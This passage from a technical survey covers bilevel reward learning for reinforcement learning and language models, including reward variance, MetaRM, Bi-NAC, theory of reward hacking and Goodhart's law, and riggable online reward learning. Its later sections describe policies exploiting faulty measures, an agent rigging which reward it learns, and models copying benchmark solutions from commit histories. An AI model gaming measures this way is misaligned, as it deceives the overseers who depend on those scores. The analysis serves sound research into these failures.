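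Using labels on pairs from the current policy is also difficult in practice, because the theory requires new labels at every outer update. Once the policy changes, the old pairs no longer come from the right distribution. With 10 comparisons per update, 1,000 updates would take 10,000 labels, a hundred times the number in the Walker test of Meta-Reward-Net.

Importance ratios could in principle make old labels usable, but they quickly become extreme. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 50-step trajectory, the ratio is about 11 for that trajectory and about 130 for a pair of them. A few labels would then dominate the estimate. Meta-Reward-Net reuses every label without correction, so its outer loop may be testing the Q-function on behaviour that the policy stopped producing long ago.

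## Reward learning through the trained policy in language models

Developers usually judge a language model's reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons that it orders as the judge did. The four-outcome example showed how the more accurate of two rewards can produce the worse policy, but it assumed a learner that always finds the best policy for its reward. Language model training usually stops long before the policy is optimal, so how quickly the policy improves under a given reward also matters.

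### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. They explain this by *reward variance*, which for a prompt x is

Var_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [ r_φ(x, y) ]

This measures how much the reward differs between answers that the current policy is likely to generate. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of those differences, and it may include comparisons between answers that the policy almost never generates.

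Suppose a policy chooses among the same four outcomes as before, but starts out picking b or c nearly every time:

| | True value | How often the policy picks it | Accurate reward | Less accurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 3 | 49.9% | 0.01 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 49.9% | 0 | −1 |
| d | 1 | 0.1% | −1 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | | 0.002 | 0.998 |

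If the policy stores one adjustable score per outcome, its true value at first rises about 200 times faster under the less accurate reward. That reward separates b from c by 2 points, while the accurate one separates them by 0.01. With enough training, the accurate reward produces the better policy, because it leads the policy to a, which is worth 10, while the other reward never leads it to anything better than b. Which reward is better therefore depends on how long training lasts, as it did in Fish-or-Bait.

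Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of true reward is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on an almost completely inaccurate one. Both proofs assume exact gradients, and the second covers only policies with a separate score for every answer.

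The same reward model can produce rewards with high variance on one language model's outputs and low variance on another's, so no single benchmark score can measure how well it works for training. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward could work better than training on the true reward if the proxy had the higher variance.

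Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so Razin and colleagues normalize the rewards before comparing them. GRPO, a common policy gradient method for language models, normalizes again during training. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, a group containing only b and c would produce equally large updates under both rewards. But the division also magnifies any error in a gap as small as 0.01. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held for GRPO too.

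### MetaRM: spreading out the rewards

Reward variance can also shrink during training. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared their rewards. After the policy was trained with PPO, most pairs received nearly equal rewards, because the reward model had been trained on answers from an earlier version of the policy.

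Their method, MetaRM, tries to restore the differences without new labels. Each update has four steps:

1. Take several answers per prompt from the current policy and compute D(φ), which grows with the absolute gaps between their rewards.
2. Make a temporary copy of the reward model with wider gaps: φ′ = φ + η ∇D(φ).
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss at φ′, using the original preference labels.
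4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters φ.

Dou and colleagues argue that this gives more weight to labelled pairs that also help the reward model distinguish the new answers. The update resembles a bilevel method, but it doesn't measure whether the policy's answers are good. D grows regardless of which answer gets the higher reward, and only the old labels indicate which one should. If the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, MetaRM could widen the reward gap in favour of the worse answer.

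The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and alternated between MetaRM and PPO. On 100 prompts per task, GPT-4 compared the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. On helpfulness, it preferred the trained model 39% of the time after one round, 62% after two, 73% after three and 67% after four. The third-round model also beat ordinary PPO on 65% of prompts and lost on 5%, though Dou and colleagues had picked the best round for this comparison.

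MetaRM was about as accurate on held-out labels as ordinary training, so an accuracy benchmark would not have shown the improvement. This fits the account of Razin and colleagues.

### EnGRICH: testing reward models on a policy

Another way to compare reward models is to train a policy on each and test the policies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnGRICH* for *generative* reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Such a model can choose correctly for bad reasons, since a guess is right half the time. EnGRICH uses 12,000 human critiques to learn which points a good critique should cover, and rewards the model both for covering those points and for choosing correctly.

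Li and colleagues built four reward models from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and used each to train the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO for 100 steps. RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF are earlier methods that also learn from human critiques, while the outcome-only model learned just from whether its choices were correct.

| Reward model | Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Policy on IFEval | Policy on AlpacaEval 2 | Policy on Arena-Hard |
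|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Outcome-only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

Accuracy predicted the ranking of the trained policies quite well here. On two of the three tests, ranking the reward models by accuracy correctly placed the ones that trained the best and worst policies and swapped only the middle two. But accuracy didn't indicate whether training would improve the policy at all. Three of the four reward models left the policy slightly worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

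These differences are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the three declines are four to seven prompts each, and EnGRICH's gain is twelve. Li and colleagues give no error bars, and four reward models are too few to measure how strongly accuracy correlates with policy quality. They also didn't use the policies' scores to change the reward models, so their experiment has no outer loop.

### Three ways to close the loop

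*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* trains a reward model and a language model together. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward fixed and learns written feedback instead. (Its first author is Utsav Singh, not the Satinder Singh who worked on optimal rewards.) *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from examples of good output, but so far without language models.

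| Method | The inner loop trains | The outer loop adjusts | Outer signal | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-free actor-critic | A language model | A reward model | Preference labels on the model's own text | Four-layer transformers |
| Learned textual feedback | A model that answers questions | A model that writes feedback | Whether the revised answer is correct | 8 billion parameters |
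| Likelihood of good data | A predictive model | The weights of a distance-based reward | The probability of recorded data | Small networks |

### A reward model and a language model trained together

The Hessian-free algorithm uses the same pair of policies as the penalty method of Gaur and colleagues, the second of which also gives a small weight w to the outer objective F. At every step, each policy takes one action, and the reward parameters move by

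φ ← φ + ζ [ ∇_φ F + ( ∇_φ r_φ(s̄, ā) − ∇_φ r_φ(s, a) ) / w ]

where (s̄, ā) comes from the second policy and (s, a) from the first. Two further estimates track the value of each state under the two policies.

Earlier penalty methods add a fixed entropy bonus, which can change the problem's solution. This algorithm gradually reduces the bonus, so it reaches an approximate stationary point of the original problem. However, the bonus has to shrink very slowly. Its weight after k steps is proportional to k^(−1/20), so it takes about a million steps to halve. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε³ for a fixed bonus.

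The proof also assumes that the Hessian of the policy's return is invertible at every θ. The two-action example violates this too, because its Hessian must be zero where it changes sign between θ = −2 and the optimum.

The language experiment trained a small model to write tweets with positive sentiment. It used PARL's outer objective. A rule-based program scored the sentiment of each text from −1 to 1 and labeled the higher-scoring text as preferred. Both the reward model and the language model were four-layer transformers. The experiment left out the entropy bonus, so it didn't test the fading schedule.

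The baselines were standard two-stage RLHF and Partial SGD, which alternated between updating the reward and the policy but left out the data-shift term. The bilevel algorithm reached clearly better sentiment than either. The paper describes the gap to standard RLHF as substantial but shows it only as curves, without giving numbers.

The comparison with Partial SGD is more informative because PARL's own experiments had no such baseline. In the earlier two-action example, leaving out the term that Partial SGD omits led to a better policy. Here the full hypergradient did better, so the incentive to make comparisons easy didn't dominate. But the evidence comes from one small task, and the same program labelled the text and produced the final scores, so a tweet full of cheerful words could score well without being a good tweet.

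### Learning feedback by its effect on the answer

Many language models now train on a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. GRPO compares the rewards of answers within a group, so a group in which every answer is wrong doesn't change the policy. When Singh and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 programming tasks with four answers per group, 74% of the groups gave no learning signal.

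Their method, Bi-NAC, adds a second language model called the *critic*. The *actor* writes a first answer, the critic writes feedback on it, and the actor writes a revised answer. Both models then learn from whether the revised answer is correct. The critic's update is

(1 + λ) g(θ) − λ g(θ*)

where g(θ) is the policy gradient for the critic's feedback when the actor has parameters θ, and θ* is the best actor for that critic. Finding θ* would require a full training run, so Bi-NAC uses a recent checkpoint of the actor in its place.

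Singh and colleagues present this as a bilevel problem, but both levels have the same objective. At the best actor, ∂F/∂θ is zero, so the part of the hypergradient that passes through the actor's training vanishes. The critic then needs only an ordinary policy gradient, and the problem amounts to training two models jointly on one score. Using an earlier checkpoint of the actor adds a term to the update, λ times the difference between g for the current actor and g for the checkpoint, which favours feedback that the actor has become better at using. The resulting update may be a helpful heuristic, but it isn't the derivative of the bilevel objective.

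The table shows the results of 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first-answer column is the final accuracy minus the reported improvement.

| | First answer correct | Revised answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model trained | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| Only the critic trained | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Actor trained with fixed, generic feedback | 32.2% | 39.6% |
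| Both trained, without the checkpoint term | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bi-NAC | 35.2% | 46.6% |

Bi-NAC scores 4.8 points higher than the version without the checkpoint term, which is the evidence for the bilevel part. But three of those points appear in the first answer, before the critic has written anything. The scores are also noisy. The first two rows both use an untrained actor, so their first answers should be about equally good, yet they differ by 3.4 points.

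An actor trained with ordinary GRPO and no feedback solved 36.6% of the problems, slightly more than Bi-NAC's actor solved on its first attempt. Bi-NAC's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from the feedback and the second attempt. Singh and colleagues also had one 1-billion-parameter model play both roles, and it reached 46.8%. Because the two roles share all their parameters in this setup, there is no separate outer variable, so the gain doesn't seem to require a strict division into two levels.

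Learned feedback looks more valuable at the largest model size. With 8-billion-parameter models, Bi-NAC scored 56.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while an actor trained with fixed feedback scored 44.6%. The two setups differ in both the critic's training and the checkpoint term, so the result supports learning the feedback but doesn't show which part of the method matters.

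### The likelihood of good data as the outer signal

Sometimes developers have good examples but no judge and no way to check new answers. The usual approach is *maximum likelihood*, which adjusts the model to make the examples as probable as possible. Benechehab and colleagues use that likelihood as the outer objective, while their inner loop trains the model by policy gradient on a learned reward plus an entropy bonus.

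A model that predicts a single number shows how this works. Suppose the recorded values y scatter around their mean with variance s², and the model draws its predictions ŷ from a normal distribution with variance b. The reward is −u(ŷ − y)², where u is the number the outer loop adjusts. Once the model has the right mean, the inner loop chooses b to maximize

−u(b + s²) + (τ/2) log b

which gives b = τ/(2u). The data are most probable when b = s², so the best reward has u = τ/(2s²). With τ = 1 and s² = 4, this is 0.125. A reward with u = 1 would give the model a variance of 0.5 and make it far too confident. The noisier the data, the less the reward should penalize a miss.

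Benechehab and colleagues prove the general version of this formula for normally distributed data. They also used implicit differentiation to learn u on artificial data, where it settled near the predicted value. They then trained networks to predict the next state of the simulated HalfCheetah robot. These are the results on one of the three data sets, and lower is better in both columns:

| Training method | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
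|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| Policy gradient, u = 1 | 1.99 | 5.28 |
| Policy gradient, learned reward | 1.90 | 2.08 |

Maximum likelihood achieved the best likelihood, which is also the outer objective of the bilevel method. This isn't surprising, since maximum likelihood optimizes that objective directly, while the bilevel method can only optimize it through a reward with very few adjustable parameters. The learned reward and the reward with u = 1 both more than halved the squared error. The outer loop mainly improved the estimate of the uncertainty.

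Benechehab and colleagues expect the approach to be useful for language models because several studies suggest that a model forgets less of what it knew when it is trained with reinforcement learning than with maximum likelihood. They leave testing the approach on language models to future work. That would need a different kind of reward, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two paragraphs as there is between two numbers.

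### What makes full bilevel training expensive

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Unrolling 100 updates would mean keeping 100 versions of the model, or 1.4 terabytes, before counting other intermediate results. The model's Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Penalty methods avoid both the unrolling and the Hessian, but they still need well-trained policies for each new reward. One Bi-NAC run with 1-billion-parameter models took 16.5 hours on a single graphics processor. Repeating a run of that length for each of 1,000 outer-loop updates would take almost two years on the same processor.

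Each method therefore makes a compromise. The Hessian-free algorithm does not train its policies to convergence, so it computes its hypergradient from partly trained policies. Bi-NAC uses a checkpoint in place of the best actor and trains only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Benechehab and colleagues restrict the reward to a few numbers, and in some experiments use their formula instead of the outer loop. The tweet experiment gets its labels from a program, which avoids paying people to compare new text at every update.

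The only language experiment that adjusted a reward model through the trained policy used four-layer transformers. The 8-billion-parameter test learned feedback under a fixed reward. Testing finished reward models, as Li and colleagues did, is practical at larger sizes because it takes one policy run per candidate. It can identify the best candidate but does not show how to improve it.

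## What the outer loop must measure, and whether the proxy returns

An outer loop can correct a bad learned reward only if the outer signal shows that the trained policy is bad. The common signals differ in how much they show, how many resources they take to collect, how much they vary by chance, and how easily a policy can score well without doing what people want.

| Outer signal | What it records | Main cost | Main source of noise | How a bad policy could score well |
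|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator score | Whatever the score's formula includes | Computing time | Random variation between runs | By exploiting an error in the formula or the simulated physics |
| Sparse success | Whether the policy completed the task | Many attempts before the first success | Few successes to average over | By meeting the success test in an unintended way |
| Validation environments | The score under conditions absent from training | Building the environments or getting access to them | The choice of environments | By exploiting a fault that all the environments share |
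| Preference labels | Which of two behaviours a judge preferred | The judge's time | Mistakes and disagreements between judges | By looking better than it is |
| Demonstrations | How an expert behaved | The expert's time | A small number of examples | By copying the expert's habits without achieving their purpose |
| Verified answers | Whether the final answer passes a check | Writing reliable checks | Faulty checks | By passing the check without solving the problem |

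A simulator score is often the easiest measure to obtain, but its formula may leave something out, and the simulated physics may differ from the real world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) addresses the second problem. It defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies unless the simulator ranks every policy exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value.

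Validation environments test the policy under more conditions, but only those that somebody included. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* about every method that judges a reward by the policy trained on it. In their example, which has the same weakness as the a-first reward, the policy makes the right choice in the test but picks the worst outcome if the best one later becomes unreachable.

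Gleave and colleagues add that such a test can reject a correct reward because the learner failed to optimize it. In a bilevel method, this rejection is reasonable if the same learner will use the reward, since a correct reward it can't learn from is no use to it. But if a better learner will use the reward later, the outer loop may have discarded the right one.

Their alternative, EPIC, compares two reward functions without training a policy. It removes differences due to potential-based shaping, then measures the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance between them is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Suppose the b-first and a-first rewards each give 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the outcomes in their ranking. Their distances from the true values are 0.53 and 0.43, so the a-first reward is closer, and it also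 trains the better policy. But this calculation requires the true values, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge are rarely available outside benchmarks.

With demonstrations, nobody has to score a policy. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) split the demonstrations for each training task into two groups, one for the inner step and one for the outer loop. The inner step compares how often the expert visited each state with how often the best policy for the current reward does, and adjusts the reward to make the first group more probable. The outer loop changes the reward's starting parameters so that the adjusted reward also makes the second group probable.

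Testing on a second group of demonstrations guards against a reward that fits only the few it was trained on. It doesn't determine what the expert wanted, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Xu and colleagues also note that covering the variety of a real task, such as opening every type of door, can take more demonstrations than is practical to collect.

Preference labels can cover goals that nobody knows how to demonstrate or write as a formula, but they record only what the judge noticed. Meta-Reward-Net's outer loss uses even less information, because it tests the Q-function on stored labels without running the new policy. An answer is easy to verify once somebody has written the check, but the result doesn't show how the policy reached the answer.

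### Why not train on the outer signal directly?

A designer who can measure the goal can reasonably use that measurement as the reward and skip the outer loop, provided the signal is frequent and easy to obtain and the learner is capable. The bilevel approach is for cases where at least one of these three conditions fails.

One such case is a sparse signal. Gupta and colleagues observe that designers can often state simply whether an agent has completed a task, but that a policy has trouble learning from this alone. A new policy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs 10,000 attempts on average to get its first useful feedback. A learned reward can give feedback at every step. However, the outer loop also needs some successes to learn from, so the first ones have to come from something else, such as a designer's hint, an exploration bonus or a language model's first guess at a reward.

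The signal may also arrive too late. In Capture the Flag, the results of several games were enough to compare two agents but revealed little about which of their thousands of actions had mattered.

Another reason is the time grading takes. Suppose a specialist needs five minutes to grade one piece of work. Training a policy on 100,000 graded pieces would take over 8,000 hours of the specialist's time. If the policies instead train on a learned reward, the specialist could grade ten pieces from each of 80 finished policies in about 67 hours. Methods such as LIRPG don't save this time, because they use the evaluation reward at every policy update rather than only on finished policies.

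Sometimes only a total score is available, as in GERS, the method of Usaratniwart and colleagues. Searching for a reward is then a much smaller problem than searching directly for policy weights that raise the score, because the learned reward in their Hopper task has only 14 weights, while even a small policy network has thousands. The inner loop learns the remaining detail from the environment, which it can observe. Usaratniwart and colleagues didn't test a direct search, so it isn't clear how large this advantage is.

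Their experiments also show that an outer loop doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of measurement needed. Scoring each policy takes 100 validation episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, which could require more simulation than the 81,920 steps of training.

Finally, even a perfect and plentiful signal may not be enough for a bounded learner. For example, Sorg and colleagues' agent couldn't remember which corridors it had searched, and more frequent fitness-based rewards would not have improved its memory.

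### The argument that the proxy returns

These replies explain why an outer loop can be useful, but they assume that the outer signal measures the right thing. The bilevel approach was meant to deal with the fact that a learned reward is an imperfect proxy, and the same complaint applies one level up:

1. The outer loop optimizes a measure of the trained policy.
2. That measure differs from what people want.
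3. Optimization exploits the difference.
4. The proxy problem has therefore moved from the learned reward to the outer signal.

The first premise is true by definition. The second has exceptions, since a measure can match a goal that is formally defined. In Hungry-Thirsty, the researchers defined fitness themselves, and a team that only wants to win at Capture the Flag can count wins. Nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful answer or a considerate robot, so the second premise is hard to deny for those goals. Whether the third premise holds depends on how much the measure differs from the goal and how hard the outer loop optimizes.

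### Almost any imperfect measure can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one reward function is a completely safe substitute for another. They call two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress under one reward and is a step backwards under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

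In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean (the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen), and each clean room is truly worth one point. A measure that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen, but it never scores a worse result above a better one. A measure that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

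This example has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Most learners can also vary the probability of each action slightly in any direction, which gives them an *open set* of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set of policies containing an open set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one gives every policy the same return.

This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which each r(s, a) counts in proportion to how often the policy takes action a in state s. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises its return under one and lowers it under the other.

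The four-outcome example shows how strict this is. The true values of a, b, c and d are 10, 3, 2 and 1. A measure that scores them 10, 3, 2 and 0 ranks all four correctly and is wrong only about d, but it can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that picks a 25% of the time and d 75% of the time has a true average value of 3.25, which is better than the 3 from always picking b. The measure gives the mixed policy only 2.5, so it prefers always picking b.

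Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies each contain an open set.

This gives the third premise only limited support, because the theorem proves that a misleading comparison exists, not that training would ever encounter it. In the example, a policy that fully optimizes the measure still picks a, the right choice. Skalse and colleagues themselves call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

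They also prove, more encouragingly, that any finite set of policies allows some unhackable measure that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* slightly corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. This happens in the two-action example, where a policy is just a probability of picking A. Any reward there ranks policies higher the more they pick A, ranks them lower the more they pick A, or ranks them all equally, so a measure that isn't constant is either exactly right or exactly reversed.

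A black-box outer loop compares a finite number of trained policies, so the finite case describes it better than the theorem about open sets does. But the finite result only guarantees that some safe measure exists for each set of policies, and the designer's measure may not be one. Nobody knows in advance which policies the search will produce.

### How often optimization makes things worse

Goodhart's law is a stronger claim than hackability. As a policy optimizes a proxy, its true performance should rise at first and then fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs. They made proxies of varying accuracy by mixing each true reward with another random reward, then trained policies on them under increasing optimization pressure, for example by reducing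 the entropy bonus.

True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which is too often to ignore, though most of the proxies didn't cause such a drop. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a designer's measure would fail.

The b-first ranking can produce the same pattern. Let a measure give 4 points to b, 3 to a, 2 to c and 1 to d, and let a policy optimize it with an entropy bonus:

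| Entropy weight | How often the policy picks a | How often it picks b | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 52% | 3.24 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 86% | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Close to zero | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Mild optimization helps because it moves the policy away from c and d, which are worse than average under both the measure and the true values. Once the policy rarely picks them, the only way to raise the measure further is to replace a with b, which makes the final policy worse than choosing at random.

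Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The visit frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, a policy can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the direction that still improves the proxy may now lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each new face, so this can happen there too.

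They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Given a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the rule stops training at the first point where further progress on the proxy could reduce a true reward allowed by that limit. This prevented the drop in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable limit on how wrong the proxy is. For an outer signal, finding that limit would require comparing the signal with a better measure.

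Whether a measure counts as harmful also depends on the policy used for comparison. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the base policy in the four-outcome example picks at random, its true value is 4, so always picking b counts as hacking. If the base policy never picks a and chooses equally among the others, its value is 2, and always picking b is an improvement. A designer who only needs to improve on current practice can therefore accept a measure that fails the test of Skalse and colleagues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method repairs are safe in this weaker sense.

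### When the policy can affect its own assessment

All of these results assume a fixed measure. If the policy's behaviour also determines how its performance is measured, the policy can score well by changing the measurement instead of performing better.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In their main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal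 but not change.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid world. Reaching the money earns 10 points if the agent should be a banker, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 point if it should be a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent has asked a parent, its learned reward gives each career half its normal weight. In one version, both parents would say doctor, but the trained agent went straight to the money without asking them. Its learned reward was 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, while an agent that reached the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

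A process can go wrong even if the agent can't change the average outcome. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to win as that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for winning and losing. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a win by white or by black, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent would choose the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

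In an ordinary bilevel method, the inner loop trains the policy on a frozen reward, so the policy gains nothing by influencing the next version of the reward. The risk that it learns to do so is greater if one agent keeps learning while its reward changes and its training objective covers the whole period. The risk can also arise in the outer loop if the policy produces the data used to judge it. In PARL, for example, the policy has an incentive to produce behaviour that makes the judge's choices easy to predict.

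As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. The agent can still try to influence people, but their changed answers no longer affect the reward. An outer loop can approximate this by collecting its labels or writing its tests before training starts. But old labels may be uninformative about new behaviour, which is why PARL collects fresh ones. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so a designer who wants to keep correcting the outer signal can't remove this risk entirely.

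### Two numerical cases

The harm an imperfect measure does depends on the kind of errors it makes. Suppose an outer loop trains policies on 100 candidate rewards and keeps the policy with the highest score. Each score is the policy's true quality plus a measurement error. Quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The best of the 100 scores is about 3.55 on average, but the policy with that score is actually worth about 1.77. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in the scores, so on average half of a high score is error. The search was still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average. With a perfect measure, the search would have found a policy worth about 2.51.

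If the errors are random noise, the designer can reduce them by averaging repeated measurements. With four scores per policy, the winner's true quality rises to about 2.24. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same every time, such as one from a formula that ignores damage to the furniture.

The second case also assumes that 1% of candidate rewards train a policy that gets the top score by exploiting a fault in the measure, and that such a policy's true value is 0. The chance that n candidates include at least one such reward is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

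| Candidates | True quality of the winner, no exploits | Chance of finding an exploit | True quality of the winner, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 22% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 500 | 2.15 | 99% | 0.01 |

With ordinary measurement error, a larger search keeps finding better policies, although their scores increasingly overstate their quality. With a rare exploit, the selected policy improves up to about 25 candidates and then gets worse, until it is no better than one picked at random. The third premise is therefore true of some errors and false of others, depending on whether the highest possible scores come from good policies or from faults in the measure.

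The 1% figure is only an illustration. If one candidate in 10,000 produced the exploit, the chance of finding one would be 4% with the 400 training runs that Eureka could use per task and 45% with the 6,000 in GERS. The formula also assumes that candidates are independent, which they aren't in an evolutionary search. Each generation builds on the best candidates from the last, so one successful exploit can quickly spread through the population.

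### Ways to limit the damage

One reply to the proxy argument is that a black-box outer loop uses its measure much less often than direct training would, so it has less opportunity to fit the policy to the measure's faults. Picking the best of 16 reward functions conveys at most four bits of information about the measure, so doing it five times conveys at most 20. This limit makes it harder for the search to build an elaborate exploit step by step, but it gives little protection against an exploit that the inner loop finds by itself. If one candidate in 100 produces such an exploit, picking it out takes fewer than seven bits.

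A second measure that neither loop uses offers better protection if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the case with 100 candidates and no exploits, a new measurement of the winner would average 1.77, showing that the original score of 3.55 was too high. If only one exploit in ten also passes the second measure, and the designer rejects every policy that fails it, the chance that an exploit among the 100 candidates gets through falls from 63% to about 10%.

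The errors have to be different, however, and the test environments in GERS don't meet this condition because they share the original reward with the validation environments. A held-out measure also stops being independent if the designer keeps changing the method until it scores well on that measure too, because the measure has then become part of the outer signal. Skalse and colleagues recommend using reward learning to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before using it. In a bilevel method, that validation has to use something other than the score used to select the policy.

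Designers can also limit which policies the outer loop can produce by giving the learned reward only a few parameters. In the four-outcome example, a policy has three probabilities that can vary freely. If the reward has only two parameters and the policy changes smoothly with them, the reachable policies form at most a surface in that three-dimensional space. A surface contains no open set of that space, so the theorem that rules out imperfect but safe measures doesn't apply. Skalse and colleagues show that some such sets of policies allow a safe measure and others don't, so restricting the reward doesn't guarantee safety. It can also exclude the best policies.

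Perhaps the best reply is that the proxy problem moves to the outer signal, which is easier to get right than a training reward. A training reward has to guide an unskilled policy step by step, and a small mistake can teach the policy to circle the centre of a room. The outer signal only has to distinguish good results from bad ones. "The robot reached the door" describes success fairly accurately, even though it is a poor training reward. This is also why BARFI can tolerate a bad hint if its evaluation reward is correct.

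### Faults in respected measures

Even a measure of correctness alone can be hard to write. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that AI developers widely used to compare their models after OpenAI published it in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had encountered its problems or solutions during training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

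OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro as well, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A separate audit in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. Some tests accepted only the exact class names in the original solution, which a model would have to guess or remember.

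These faults matter most for the highest scores. If 20% of the problems can't be solved from their descriptions, a model that works only from those descriptions can score at most about 80%, apart from lucky guesses. A model that scores 90% must have passed some tests through luck, memory or copying. An outer loop that trained policies on many candidate rewards and kept the highest scorer could therefore select for luck, memory or copying.

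Neither audit was a bilevel reward experiment, so they don't show how much an outer loop would have exploited these benchmarks. But they weaken the reply that success is easy to define. People found the faults by inspecting individual problems and attempts, and an outer loop that receives only the final score can't do that.
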